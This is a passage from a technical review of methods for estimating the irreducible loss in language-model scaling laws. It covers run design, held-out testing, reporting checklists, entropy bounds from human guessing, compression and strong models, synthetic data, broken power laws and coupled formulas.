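No fitting method can recover information that the runs do not contain. A wide range of model sizes matters most for estimating E, and the largest affordable runs matter because their losses are closest to it. In practice, the range is often narrow. Of the 51 papers that Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed, only 13 trained models with more than 2 billion parameters. Most of the surveyed papers that reported how many data points they used had fewer than 50 per scaling law.

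Runs in the middle of the range take relatively little compute and can help distinguish the candidate curves. The three near-equal curves from the previous section, with E between 1.75 and 1.87, differ from their neighbours by about 0.02 nats at both 10^9 and 10^11 parameters. If the data grow in proportion to the model, a run at 10^11 takes 10,000 times as much compute. Repeating the smaller run is therefore a much more efficient way to choose among the curves, provided that the formula is right, but only the larger run also tests the formula at the scale that matters for forecasts.

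*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li et al., 2026) automates this kind of choice. Its method keeps several plausible fits and estimates how much each possible run would reduce the uncertainty of predictions at large scale, counting both the uncertainty within each fit and the disagreement between fits. It then divides the expected reduction by a power of the run's cost. On 65 scaling laws from eight kinds of experiment, the method often came close to the accuracy of a fit to all the runs while using about 10 percent of the training budget. However, it aims for accurate predictions, which do not require an accurate E, and it assumes that the chosen formula is correct.

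Schram and colleagues report saving up to 98.7 percent of the compute by stopping unpromising runs early, but they fitted straight lines, so their results do not show whether the remaining runs would be enough to determine the irreducible loss, E.

For the two-variable formula, the ratio of tokens to parameters should vary as well. Suppose that every run uses k tokens per parameter, so that D = kN. The formula becomes

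L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

If α and β are nearly equal, the last two terms shrink almost in step, and it is hard to estimate much more than their sum from the runs. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that the difficulty of separating A from B grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. The gap is 0.054 in Hoffmann's original fit and 0.018 in Epoch's, so the difficulty is roughly nine times as great with Epoch's values.

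Estimating E can still be possible when all the runs share a single ratio. If the exponents are equal, the formula reduces to E plus a single power-law term in N, and the runs can determine both terms, but not how the loss changes with the ratio.

Kricheli and colleagues compared two designs for choosing training runs, using models of 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. One design used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other combined 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes. Curves fitted to the second design predicted held-out losses better in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons, with a typical error of 0.156 nats against 0.237. Curves fitted to the first design had matched their own training runs more closely, so closeness of fit was a poor guide to accuracy on held-out runs.

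The advantage is less clear for other data. In five public collections with 984 fully trained runs, many of them larger, the more varied designs did better in only 47 percent of comparisons between equal numbers of runs. Varied ratios also do not guarantee a sensible E, as one of the team's fits to the varied runs on Wikipedia text put E at zero, the lowest value allowed. For a new ladder, the team suggests splitting the runs equally between two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, and spacing the model sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale.

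Researchers can get more data from each run by including losses recorded partway through training. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, who fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 published models, recommend this. *(Mis)Fitting* found that intermediate losses sometimes made the fits more stable, but the benefit was unreliable. One difficulty is that developers usually shrink the step size towards the end of training, which lowers the loss, so a model halfway through a long run has a higher loss than one whose training was planned to end there. Losses from the same run also share much of their noise, so an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

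Poorly tuned runs distort the curve too. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer found that the fitted law changed dramatically when they used one learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, for all their models instead of tuning it for each size. Barkeshli and colleagues tried 14 learning rates, trained three models with different random seeds at each, and kept the lowest loss. Taking the best of three seeds lowers the expected loss by about 0.85 standard deviations of the seed noise. If that standard deviation is 0.02 nats at every model size, the fitted E falls by 0.017 nats, while A and α stay the same.

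### Testing the fit on larger runs

The best check on a fitted curve is to use it to predict the losses of larger runs that were left out of the fit. The Delphi suite has seven such runs, in addition to the 81 that Mlodozeniec and Frei used for fitting. The largest took 10^23 operations, about 300 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit.

Such a test distinguishes rival curves better when their predictions are further apart. Suppose a researcher has fitted curves to the losses of models with 10^8 to 10^10 parameters and then trains one with 10^11. The straight line from the earlier example predicts a loss of 1.72 nats, and the true curve gives 1.89, so one run is enough to reject the line and show that the curve needs a constant. But the curves with E = 1.75 and E = 1.87 predict 1.87 and 1.91. Each differs from the true curve by only about the variation between seeds, so the same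 run may not determine the value of the constant.

A useful test compares the curve's prediction error on the large test runs with the errors of simpler alternatives, such as a straight line, and with the noise between repeated runs. Researchers should choose the formula and the fitting criterion before they look at the test runs. If they try several versions and keep the one that predicts best, as Alabdulmohsin's team advised for choosing parameters, they need a still larger run for an independent test. After testing, they can add the large runs to the fit to help narrow the range for E.

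### What to report with a fitted E

Published papers often leave out the details that a reader would need to judge an estimate. In the *(Mis)Fitting* survey, 45 of the 51 papers quantified a scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted it and only 19 provided analysis code. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or training compute. Most reported no meaningful check of the fitted law. The survey proposes a checklist that covers the formula, the training runs, the collection of losses and the fitting procedure. A report that gives a value for E should state:

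- The units of the loss, the evaluation text and the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. An E in nats per token means little without them.
- The formula, what x measures, and what the researchers held fixed.
- The number of runs, their range of sizes and of tokens per parameter, any runs left out, and the lowest measured loss. In the four-run example, E is 0.08 nats below the lowest loss, so it is an extrapolation by that distance.
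- Whether each loss comes from one run, an average over seeds or the best of several, and how much repeated runs vary.
- The residual, the penalty and its cutoff, the limits on each parameter, and the starting values. If E ended at one of its limits, the data have given only a bound.
- An interval for E and the method behind it, together with the values of α that go with each end. For the four runs, that means reporting that E = 1.77 goes with α = 0.30 and E = 1.84 with α = 0.39.
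- How E changes when the researchers drop the smallest runs, drop the largest run or switch the penalty.
- The errors on held-out larger runs, and how far those runs lie beyond the fitted ones.
- The individual losses with their values of N and D, so that others can repeat the fit without reading the numbers off a graph.

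## Can the irreducible loss be measured without fitting the loss curve?

If E were known from another source, a researcher could subtract it from the losses and estimate α from the slope of a straight line. E would have to be accurate to about 0.015 nats per token to give a reliable exponent for a model with 10 billion parameters. None of the methods researchers have tried comes close to that accuracy for ordinary text.

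### Guessing games and compression

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a person guess each letter of a passage from the preceding text until the guess was right, and recorded how many guesses each letter took. An identical twin, who would make the same guesses, could rebuild the passage from these counts, so their entropy is an upper bound on the entropy of the text. Shannon also derived a lower bound from the counts. With about 100 letters of context, the upper bound was 1.3 bits per character and the lower bound was 0.6.

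The lower bound holds only if the subject always guesses letters in the order of their true probabilities, which no person does. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had people bet on the next letter instead of guessing it and got about 1.3 bits per character. This estimate is also an upper bound unless the bettor knows the true probabilities.

One bit is 0.693 nats, so the conversion to the units of a scaling law is

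nats per token = 0.693 × bits per character × characters per token

The last factor depends on the tokeniser. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) tested several families of models on the same web pages. Based on its counts, a token averages 4.7 bytes for Pythia and 4.9 for Delphi, and in English a byte is nearly always one character. An entropy of one bit per character is therefore 3.26 nats per token for Pythia and 3.41 for Delphi.

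At 4.7 characters per token, Shannon's range becomes 1.95 to 4.24 nats per token. To estimate E to within 0.015 nats, an experiment would have to measure the entropy to within 0.005 bits per character. It would also have to use the text that the models predict, which includes capitals, digits and punctuation. Shannon used only 26 letters and the space.

The measured entropy also depends on the amount of context. Shannon inferred that the entropy per character levels off after about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), measured it with language models and found that in many texts it keeps falling until the context reaches at least 10,000 characters. Their measurements are noisy at long contexts, by about 0.02 bits per character (0.065 nats per token) according to *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), which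 uses them to test a theory of the slow decline.

Compression programs can replace the human subjects. The size of a compressed text is an upper bound on its information content, apart from a small allowance for the program, and the bound per character tightens as the text gets longer. Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016), in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language*, compressed texts of up to several gigabytes and extrapolated the compressed size per character to infinite length. The extrapolated rates were positive, but about 20 percent lower than the measured ones. They were estimated as a parameter of a fitted curve, so they have the same weakness as a fitted E, except that the extrapolation is over text length instead of model size.

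### The loss of the best existing model

Any model's expected loss on new text is an upper bound on the entropy of that text. Finding this bound doesn't require fitting a curve, and a better model gives a tighter bound. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) obtains a bound of 2.56 nats per token this way for one collection of texts. The gap between the bound and the entropy is the model's reducible loss, which is what the researcher wanted to find by estimating E.

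Ravanbakhsh and colleagues needed a value of E for small models that read educational web text one byte at a time. Under the same conditions, with at most 512 bytes of context, the best available model, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte, which they used as the upper end of their range for E. They extrapolated their working value of 0.593 from the losses of published models, so it depends on a fitted curve. At 4.7 bytes per token, the two values differ by 0.14 nats per token, nearly the whole reducible loss of the example curve at 10 billion parameters.

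The choice of E hardly mattered for their small models. Even the largest, with about 170 million parameters, had a reducible loss that was large compared with the difference between the two values. Raising E from 0.593 to 0.638 changed the exponent of the reducible loss only from 0.187 to 0.199. A good upper bound can therefore be used in place of E when the fitted models are far worse than the model that gives the bound.

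For public models, they fitted a common floor to 28 sets of models from five families, using web pages from August 2026. The fit allowed any floor from 0.260 to 0.352 nats per byte. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached 0.334 on the same pages, which ruled out the top fifth of that range. The table converts these figures to common units, assuming 4.7 characters or bytes per token throughout:

| Estimate | Bits per character or byte | Nats per token |
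|---|---|---|
| Shannon's bounds, 100 letters of context | 0.6 to 1.3 | 1.95 to 4.24 |
| Best model, educational text, 512 bytes of context | 0.638 | 2.08 |
| Extrapolated floor, same conditions | 0.593 | 1.93 |
| Best model, recent web pages | 0.481 | 1.57 |
| Fitted floor, recent web pages | 0.458 (0.375 to 0.481) | 1.49 (1.22 to 1.57) |

The best model's loss on recent pages is below 1.82 nats per token, Epoch's estimate of E for Hoffmann's data. That does not refute the estimate, because the text and the tokens differ, and changing the text alone can change the loss substantially. GLM-4.5-Base had a loss of 0.353 nats per byte on the recent pages and 0.417 on C4, whose pages date from 2019. Both samples are cleaned English web pages, yet at 4.7 bytes per token their losses differ by 0.30 nats per token.

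A low loss is a valid bound only if the model has not seen the test text, since a model that has memorised a page can predict it with almost no loss. The team therefore chose recent pages. In one comparison on C4, they used an older estimate of the floor, 0.437 nats per byte, and both GLM-4.5-Base and DeepSeek-V3-Base scored below it. Either the old estimate was too high or the models had seen some of the pages, and it is impossible to tell which from the losses alone.

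Averaging the predictions of several models gives a tighter bound. Three Delphi models with 9.7 billion parameters, trained from different random seeds, had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte. When the team averaged the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaled the results to sum to one, the loss fell to 0.435. The reducible loss of a single model must therefore be at least 0.011 nats per byte on average. The team's central estimate of the irreducible loss implies a reducible loss of about 0.129, so disagreement among the three models accounts for less than a tenth of it, and the rest comes from errors they share.

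If a model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the frequencies of the outcomes, the average entropy of its predictions equals its own loss, which can be well above E. For example, a model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall frequency of each token is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is very high. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues adjusted the probabilities of 45 public models to improve their calibration, the loss fell by less than 0.34 percent. The models were close to calibrated by this test, but the test does not measure how far their losses were above E.

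The team also estimated the reducible loss without using E, by measuring the KL divergence from a stronger reference model's predictions to a weaker model's. For the smaller Qwen models, for example, the reference was Qwen2.5-72B. The method can estimate the reducible loss for a single passage, but it is exact only if the reference predicts perfectly, and the results change with the choice of reference.

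### Data with a known entropy

Researchers can calculate the entropy exactly if they generate the data themselves. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks, in which a walker moves through a network of linked points and the model predicts the next point. In the simplest version, the walker is equally likely to move to any neighbouring point, so the next step from a point with k neighbours has an entropy of ln k. The walker visits each point in proportion to its number of neighbours, so the entropy per step is the average of ln k over all points, weighted by k.

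One of their networks had 8,192 points and 53,292 randomly placed links, so each point had 13 neighbours on average. The entropy is then about 2.60 nats per step, and no model can achieve a lower loss in the long run. A simple table of counts approaches this limit with an excess loss proportional to 1/D, where D is the number of observed steps.

Such data allow a direct test of the fitting methods, because the fitted constant can be compared with the entropy. The losses are also much less noisy than those for text. The fits of loss against model size had a typical error of about 0.0001 nats on this network, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 nats in the team's experiments with two-layer models on web text. A method that fails on random walks will probably fail on text, but success on random walks is weaker evidence that a method will work on text, because text produces noisier losses and smaller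 exponents.

The team also produced data closer to language by training transformers with one, two or four layers on web text and sampling new text from them. The entropy of this text can be estimated accurately, although they write that computing it is not feasible because it would take a number of samples exponential in the length of the sequence. The transformer that generates a sequence also gives the exact probability of every token in it, so the average of −ln p over its own samples is an unbiased estimate of the entropy. The loss on single tokens varies by a few nats, so a million tokens would reduce the error to several thousandths of a nat, or somewhat more if neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated. Researchers could therefore test a fitted E on fairly realistic text with a known irreducible loss.

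Instead, Barkeshli and colleagues used the smallest constant from their fits as a rough estimate of the entropy. This gave 5.40 nats per token for text generated from word-pair frequencies, 4.04 and 3.81 for text from the one-layer and two-layer transformers, and 3.18 for real web text. The order is plausible, since better generators produce more predictable text. The values are less certain, because the smallest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, while limited data or model size makes each estimate too high.

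### Cancelling terms instead of fitting them

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, estimated the limit from two errors measured at once. A classifier does better on its training examples than on new ones, and the gap closes as the training set grows. They assumed that the two errors approach the same limit a from opposite sides at the same rate:

test error = a + b·D^(−α)

training error = a − b·D^(−α)

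The test and training errors add up to 2a, so half their sum gives the limit, a, at any single training set size. The test error minus the training error is 2b·D^(−α), a pure power law, which is a straight line on log-log axes. For example, if the test error is 0.26 and the training error is 0.22, the limit is 0.24.

Classical statistics supports the symmetry for models with few parameters and plenty of data, but large neural networks can break it badly. If a network memorises its training set, its training error is zero and the method puts the limit at half the test error, whatever the true value. Most language models, by contrast, see each text only once, so the loss on a new batch, measured before the model learns from it, is already a test loss, and there is no gap between training and test loss to use. Researchers could measure the loss on old batches after training, but even if the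 symmetry held, this would give the limit for a network of that size, which is E plus the size term A/N^α.

Subtracting one loss from another removes the constant instead. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, apply this to context length. Let H_n be the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, and let L_n be a model's loss with that much context. The team assumes that H_n falls as a power law towards a limit:

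H_n = H_∞ + c·n^(−γ)

With enough training data, L_n approaches H_n, so the difference L_n − L_(n−1) approaches H_n − H_(n−1). The limit H_∞ appears in both entropies and cancels. For large n the difference is approximately

−γc·n^(−γ−1)

Plotted on log-log axes, the size of this difference forms a straight line with slope −(γ + 1), so a researcher can find γ and c without knowing H_∞. Any error that is the same at both context lengths also cancels.

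The same cancellation means that H_∞ can't be recovered from the differences alone, because adding 1 nat to every loss would leave them unchanged. Recovering the limit requires starting from a measured loss and adding up all the remaining differences out to infinite context, most of which must come from the fitted power law. The team estimates γ at 0.325 for TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by language models, and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. With exponents this small, halving the distance to the limit takes about 8 times as much context for the stories and 14 times as much for Wikipedia. The differences also become tiny. If c is 1 nat and γ is 0.325, the hundredth token of context lowers the loss by only 0.0007 nats.

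Cagnetta and colleagues use the differences to derive a theory, not to measure E. They argue that more data lets a model use more distant tokens, and that this determines how fast the loss falls. If the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β), the exponent for data should be γ/(2β). The predicted exponents, 0.185 for the stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia, agree with the measured learning curves.

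If α could be estimated from the statistics of text, finding E would take only a straight-line fit on ordinary axes. If the reducible loss is 1 nat in the smallest run and the data span a thousandfold range, the stated uncertainty of 0.013 in the exponent for the stories would add about 0.035 nats of uncertainty to E.

But the theory does not yet remove the need to estimate the irreducible loss. To line up the curves for different context lengths, the team multiplied the raw losses by n^γ without first subtracting H_∞, which is valid only if H_∞ is negligible over the range they studied. If half of the loss at those context lengths were irreducible, the true γ would be about twice the measured slope. In a separate test with up to 12 tokens of context, they needed the limits H_n. They found each one by fitting a curve, trying values in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one that made the remaining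 loss closest to a straight line.

### Is the fitted constant the entropy of the data?

Even a perfect measurement of entropy would give the irreducible loss only if the loss curve levels off at that entropy. This happens if the KL divergence, which makes up the rest of the loss, shrinks to zero with scale.

The image experiments of Henighan and colleagues are the best evidence for reading the constant as an entropy. The reducible loss followed a power law even where it was a tiny part of the total. For photographs of 16 by 16 pixels, the fits against model size and compute both gave a constant of 2.64 nats per colour value, and at 32 by 32 they gave 2.20 and 2.21. The totals per picture are also consistent with one another. They were 602 nats at 8 by 8 pixels, 2,026 at 16 by 16 and 6,806 at 32 by 32, rising about 3.4-fold each time the number of pixels quadrupled. A small picture is roughly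 a summary of the larger one, so its entropy should be lower. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so quadrupling the pixels should less than quadruple the entropy.

The two constants agreed less closely when another network first compressed photographs of 64 by 64 pixels into a grid of codes. They were 3.99 and 4.09 nats per code for a grid of 256 codes, and 3.07 and 3.17 for a grid of 1,024. This gap of 0.10 nats is at least 40 percent of the reducible loss that the fits give for a billion-parameter model.

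Interpreting the irreducible loss as the entropy of the data requires three assumptions besides the one that an unlimited transformer would reproduce the data exactly. The test data must come from the same distribution as the training data. The power law must continue far beyond the largest run. The entropy must be that of the next token given only what the model receives, which depends on the encoding and the context length.

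Henighan's harder mathematics problems do not meet the assumption about test data, because they go beyond the problems in training. Each problem has one correct answer, so the answers have no entropy once the question is known. The two positive constants fitted to these problems therefore cannot be the entropy of the answers, but they may reflect a lasting failure to generalise or an error in the fit.

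The training method can also change the fitted constant E, which rose by 0.21 nats when Lovelace's team changed the weight decay. The size of the network and its context can change it further. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the two-variable formula to two-layer transformers trained on web text with at most 100 tokens of context, and got E = 2.802. Another of their fits to small models gave 3.342. Both are far above the 1.82 for Hoffmann's data. Differences in text and tokenization explain part of the gap, but the loss of a two-layer model with 100 tokens of context can at best approach the entropy of a token given those 100 tokens, and it may level off above that entropy however wide the model is.

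Barkeshli and colleagues also argue that natural language has no intrinsic entropy, because no true generative model exists to define one. The same difficulty arises with images. If the data distribution for Henighan's photographs were a random draw from the 100 million pictures in the collection, its entropy would be at most ln 10⁸, or about 18 nats per picture, far below even the 602 nats fitted to the smallest pictures. The fitted constant can therefore only describe an imagined larger population from which the photographs came. This idealisation is reasonable and common in statistics, but it means that no one can look up the true value to check the fit.

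A fitted constant can also be positive when the true limit is zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained networks to reconstruct the internal activity of GPT-4 from a small number of active units chosen from a much larger set. An infinitely large set would allow perfect reconstruction even with one active unit, because some unit would match any pattern of activity. The team did not at first expect to need a constant, but adding one substantially improved the fits. On a scale where always predicting the average activity gives an error of 1, their formula levels off at about 0.20 with 32 active units and 0.18 with 128.

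Gao and colleagues suggest that the activity may contain unstructured noise, which is very hard to reconstruct. With one active unit, halving the squared error on pure noise in d dimensions takes roughly 2^(d/2) times as many units, or about 10^15 times as many for 100 dimensions. A part of the loss that falls this slowly looks constant over any range of sizes researchers can train, so the fit includes it in E. If language contains patterns that are nearly as hard to learn, the fitted E for text is higher than the entropy.

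Researchers could test whether the constant E is the entropy of the text without knowing that entropy. A lossless tokeniser changes the number of tokens in a document but not the document's total entropy. If E is an entropy, fits with two tokenisers should therefore give the same E per byte, provided that both sets of models see the same text and equally long contexts. Moving from 4.7 to 4.9 bytes per token should raise an E of 1.82 nats per token to about 1.90. That difference would be hard to measure reliably with a standard error of 0.03 nats on each estimate, so a better experiment would compare ordinary tokens with single bytes, for which E should be only about 0.39 nats.

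## Is the bend always caused by an irreducible loss?

A language model's loss must level off somewhere because text is partly unpredictable, but the bend in a particular set of measurements may have other causes. In a power law plus a constant E, only the constant can flatten the curve, so any flattening affects the fitted value of E. Badly tuned large models, repeated data or an exponent that shrinks with scale can all raise that value. Other problems hide part of the bend, which lowers the fitted E.

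### Runs that are too small for the power law

A power law cannot hold at very small scales, where it would give losses worse than guessing. The simulated task of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues shows what happens there. They drew points from the surface of a sphere in 100 dimensions, labelled each one by which side of a fixed plane it lay on, and flipped some labels at random, which set a known error floor of 0.2. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on growing numbers of points.

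The error started near the level of guessing, then fell quickly without following a power law, and finally followed one. A power law plus a constant extrapolated accurately only after the team dropped all the points from the first two stages.

They proposed a four-parameter form that also covers the early stages. In the notation used here it is

(L − E)/(L₀ − L)^p = A·x^(−α)

where L₀ is the loss from random guessing, which is known in advance. The derivation starts from a weighted average of L₀ and E, with the weight on L₀ shrinking as x grows. Rearranging that average gives the equation with p = 1, an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic size axis. The extra parameter p makes the form more flexible, and setting it to zero restores the ordinary power law plus a constant. Whatever the value of p, the denominator is almost constant once L is close to E, so the tail is a power law with exponent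 α.

An invented curve of this kind, with p = 1, L₀ = 0.5, E = 0.2 and α = 0.5, shows how early points distort the usual fit. Each row gives the power law plus a constant that passes through three noise-free errors:

| Training examples | Errors | Fitted E | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^2, 10^3, 10^4 | 0.428, 0.350, 0.272 | no solution | no solution |
| 10^3, 10^4, 10^5 | 0.350, 0.272, 0.227 | 0.167 | 0.24 |
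| 10^4, 10^5, 10^6 | 0.272, 0.227, 0.209 | 0.197 | 0.39 |
| 10^5, 10^6, 10^7 | 0.227, 0.209, 0.203 | 0.200 | 0.46 |

In the first row, the error falls by the same amount at each step, so it shows no sign of levelling off. Early points therefore make E too low here rather than creating a false floor. The exponent approaches its true value more slowly than E does, and is still 7 percent too low in the last row.

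Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the form by fitting the first half of a learning curve and predicting the second half. It gave the best predictions in more than 70 percent of 72 image-classification tasks. For five language models with 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters, it did about as well as the power law plus a constant. Both had typical errors of 0.2 percent or less, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 percent for a pure power law. This suggests that the language models were already past the early stages, and that a constant helped for some other reason. But the test reached only twice as far as the fitted data, and many curves would still give similar predictions over that range.

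### An exponent that changes with scale

The reducible loss might follow one power law at small scales and a different one at large scales. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for such curves, borrowed from astrophysics. With one break it is

L = E + A·x^(−c₀)·[1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

The reducible loss falls with exponent c₀ far below the size d, where the bracket is close to 1, and with exponent c₀ + c₁ far above d. The constant f determines how gradual the change is. Every further break multiplies the formula by another bracket and adds three constants.

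This formula shows how hard it is to tell a floor from a change of exponent. If E = 0, c₁ = −c₀ and f = 1/c₀, the formula reduces to

L = A·x^(−c₀) + A·d^(−c₀)

The last term does not depend on x, so this is a power law plus a constant. A floor is therefore equivalent to a break after which the exponent is exactly zero. If the second exponent is slightly above zero, there is no floor at all, yet the curve can look almost the same. For example, the curve

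L = 1.924·(N/10^9)^(−0.01) + 0.2504·(N/10^9)^(−0.4103)

is a broken power law with E = 0. It passes through the losses of the example curve at three sizes:

| Parameters | Loss with E = 1.817 (nats) | Loss with E = 0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 2.613 | 2.613 |
| 10^9 | 2.174 | 2.174 |
| 10^10 | 1.978 | 1.978 |
| 10^11 | 1.889 | 1.875 |
| 10^12 | 1.850 | 1.810 |

Between 10^8 and 10^10 parameters, the two curves differ by less than 0.003 nats, so no realistic number of runs in that range could separate them. At 10^11, the difference is still smaller than the variation of roughly 0.02 nats that Kaplan's team saw between seeds. The second curve approaches zero, but halving its slow term takes about 10^30 times as many parameters.

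Text has positive entropy, so E = 0 cannot be right for language. But a slowly falling term can be combined in the same way with any floor between zero and 1.8 nats. If the exponent is allowed to change, the runs put an upper limit on E but provide little evidence of how far below that limit it lies.

Caballero and colleagues used Alabdulmohsin's collection of learning curves to compare their formula with four simpler ones, including the power law plus a constant and the four-parameter form. Their formula extrapolated best on 69 percent of the image tasks and 75 percent of the language tasks. The next best formula led on 14 percent of the image tasks, and no other formula led on more than 10 percent of the language tasks. These percentages show how often each formula came first, but not by how much. Their formula can also describe an error that rises before it falls, which matters more for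 scores on specific tasks than for next-token loss.

The usual objection to a broken power law is that a formula with more constants fits past data better but may predict new data worse. A broken power law with one break has six constants, as many as some ladders have model sizes. *Practical Scaling Laws* notes that three extra constants automatically improve the fit to the training runs, so it judges formulas by their errors on held-out runs. On Hoffmann's data, a version with two breaks had a typical error of 6.7 percent on the runs that used the most compute, against 2.3 percent for the two-variable formula. This is not a clean example of overfitting, because the test combined parameter count, data and compute into a single variable, and the broken power law also fitted the training runs badly, with an error of 6.4 percent against 1.8 percent.

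### Parameter counts, tuning and the compute-optimal frontier

The way researchers count parameters can bend a line that would otherwise be straight. The clearest case is the best model size for a given amount of compute. The irreducible loss E has no effect on it, because adding a constant to every loss does not change which model has the lowest loss. Under the two-variable formula, the best size is an exact power of compute, so any curvature on a log-log plot needs another explanation.

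Kaplan's team found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and Hoffmann's team found about 0.50. Pearce and Song traced most of this gap to the embedding parameters, which Kaplan's team did not count. When they rewrote the two-variable formula in terms of non-embedding parameters, the relation between best size and compute was no longer a power law. With Epoch's constants, the local exponent is 0.76 for the smallest models, rises to nearly 1 at about 2 million parameters, and falls towards 0.51 for large models. A straight line fitted to simulated runs over Kaplan's range of sizes had an exponent of 0.78 with these constants and 0.74 with Hoffmann's original ones.

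They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings, although the losses were the same. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the effect with two-layer transformers and also got an exponent of 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Miscounting parameters can also change the fitted E. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) added the same number to the size of every model in Hoffmann's data and refitted the formula. As this number went from about −40 million to +40 million, E rose from 1.565 to 1.897 nats and α from 0.199 to 0.481. Adding 40 million parameters nearly doubles the size of the smallest model, which has 42 million, but hardly changes that of a model with 16 billion. This compresses the small end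 of the logarithmic size axis, so the loss seems to fall more steeply there and the curve looks more bent. Multiplying every size by the same factor is much less harmful, since A can absorb the change.

Poor tuning bends the curve by raising some losses more than others. Pearce and Song summarise a study by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), who reproduced Kaplan's study in large-scale experiments and also found that parameter counting was the main cause of the gap. The next cause was that the warmup period, when the step size rises from zero, was too long for small models. The third was incomplete tuning of other training settings.

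Poor tuning distorts the fitted E most when it affects the largest model. In a fit to the example curve at 10^8, 10^9 and 10^10 parameters, poor tuning that adds 0.05 nats to the smallest model's loss raises E from 1.82 to 1.84, but the same error in the largest model's loss raises it to 1.95. Retuning the largest model is therefore a more useful check than retuning the smallest, though it takes more compute.

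Barkeshli and colleagues suggest, more radically, that the power law in model size might disappear altogether if models of every size were trained with the best possible method. Small models often do badly because training fails to find good parameter values, even though such values exist. Nobody can run the experiment that would test this, but the possibility is a reason to treat α and E as properties of a training method as well as of the text.

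Hoffmann's team noticed curvature in their compute-optimal frontier, the set of models with the lowest loss for each amount of compute. Lines fitted to the small, middle and large parts of the frontier gave different forecasts. The best model size also grew more slowly at large budgets. The irreducible loss E cannot explain that slowdown, though it would explain curvature in the loss. The team took the slowdown as a sign that the best large models might be even smaller than their rule implied, but did not account for it in their fits. Embeddings are an unlikely cause because the team included them in their parameter counts.

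### Rivals to the two-variable formula

In the two-variable formula, the benefit of a larger model does not depend on how much data it sees. Barkeshli and colleagues used 240 of Hoffmann's runs to compare the formula with two methods that assume no particular equation. One was a small neural network that predicts the loss from N and D. The other was kernel regression, which predicts the loss from those of runs with similar N and D. They fitted each method to 80 percent of the runs, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

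Both flexible methods had almost half the mean squared error of the formula on the held-out runs. In one set of the team's own experiments, the formula's error was 30 to 40 times that of the flexible methods. This is good evidence that the formula misses some real structure. But runs held out at random lie among the fitted ones, so the test measures how well a method interpolates, not how well it extrapolates. The flexible methods also give no value for E.

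*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) identified an interaction between parameters and data that the two-variable formula misses. The mixed derivative measures how the benefit of extra parameters changes as data grow, and under the formula it is zero everywhere, whatever the constants. The paper estimated this derivative for Farseer, a public set of 404 training runs, by fitting a small curved surface around each run. It was nonzero across the whole grid and mostly negative. A negative value means that extra parameters help more when there are more data.

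They therefore added one exponent, k, to the formula:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is the two-variable formula. Kaplan and colleagues had used a similar coupled form, but without a constant and with linked exponents. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on Farseer and on SK-Grid, the team's own grid of 134 runs. On SK-Grid, the coupled form reduced the average error from 0.83 to 0.39 percent for larger models and from 1.44 to 0.58 percent for larger datasets. On three runs with both a larger model and a larger dataset than any in the grid, the error fell from 5.17 to 0.70 percent. On seven such runs from Farseer, it barely fell, from 2.46 to 2.31 percent.

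Changing the formula also lowered E substantially, from 1.75 to 1.14 on SK-Grid and from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer. Across refits of each formula to different subsets of the runs, E varied by only 0.01 to 0.06.

Changing the formula moves E so far because of another trade-off. With unlimited data, the coupled form becomes

L = E + A^k·N^(−kα)

which is still a power law plus a constant, but with exponent kα. On SK-Grid this exponent is about 0.23, compared with 0.34 for the two-variable formula. A slower decline accounts for part of the loss that the two-variable formula assigns to the floor. Videau and colleagues do not interpret the value near zero as evidence that the floor vanishes. None of their runs reached the scale at which the loss stops falling, so the data determine the total loss but not how to divide it between k and E.

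The coupled form is not always better. On Hoffmann's original data and on a set of losses for computer code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the form was about as accurate as the two-variable formula. Kricheli and colleagues fitted Kaplan's version to runs with fixed ratios of tokens to parameters and tested it on more varied runs. It explained 50 percent of the variation in the loss, against 78 percent for the two-variable formula. That result is weak evidence about coupling itself, because Kaplan's version also has no floor and the optimiser left some of its constants at their starting values in a fifth of the fits.

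*Practical Scaling Laws* changes the formula in a different way. It distinguishes the number of unique training examples, D, from the total number seen, T, which is larger when training repeats the data:

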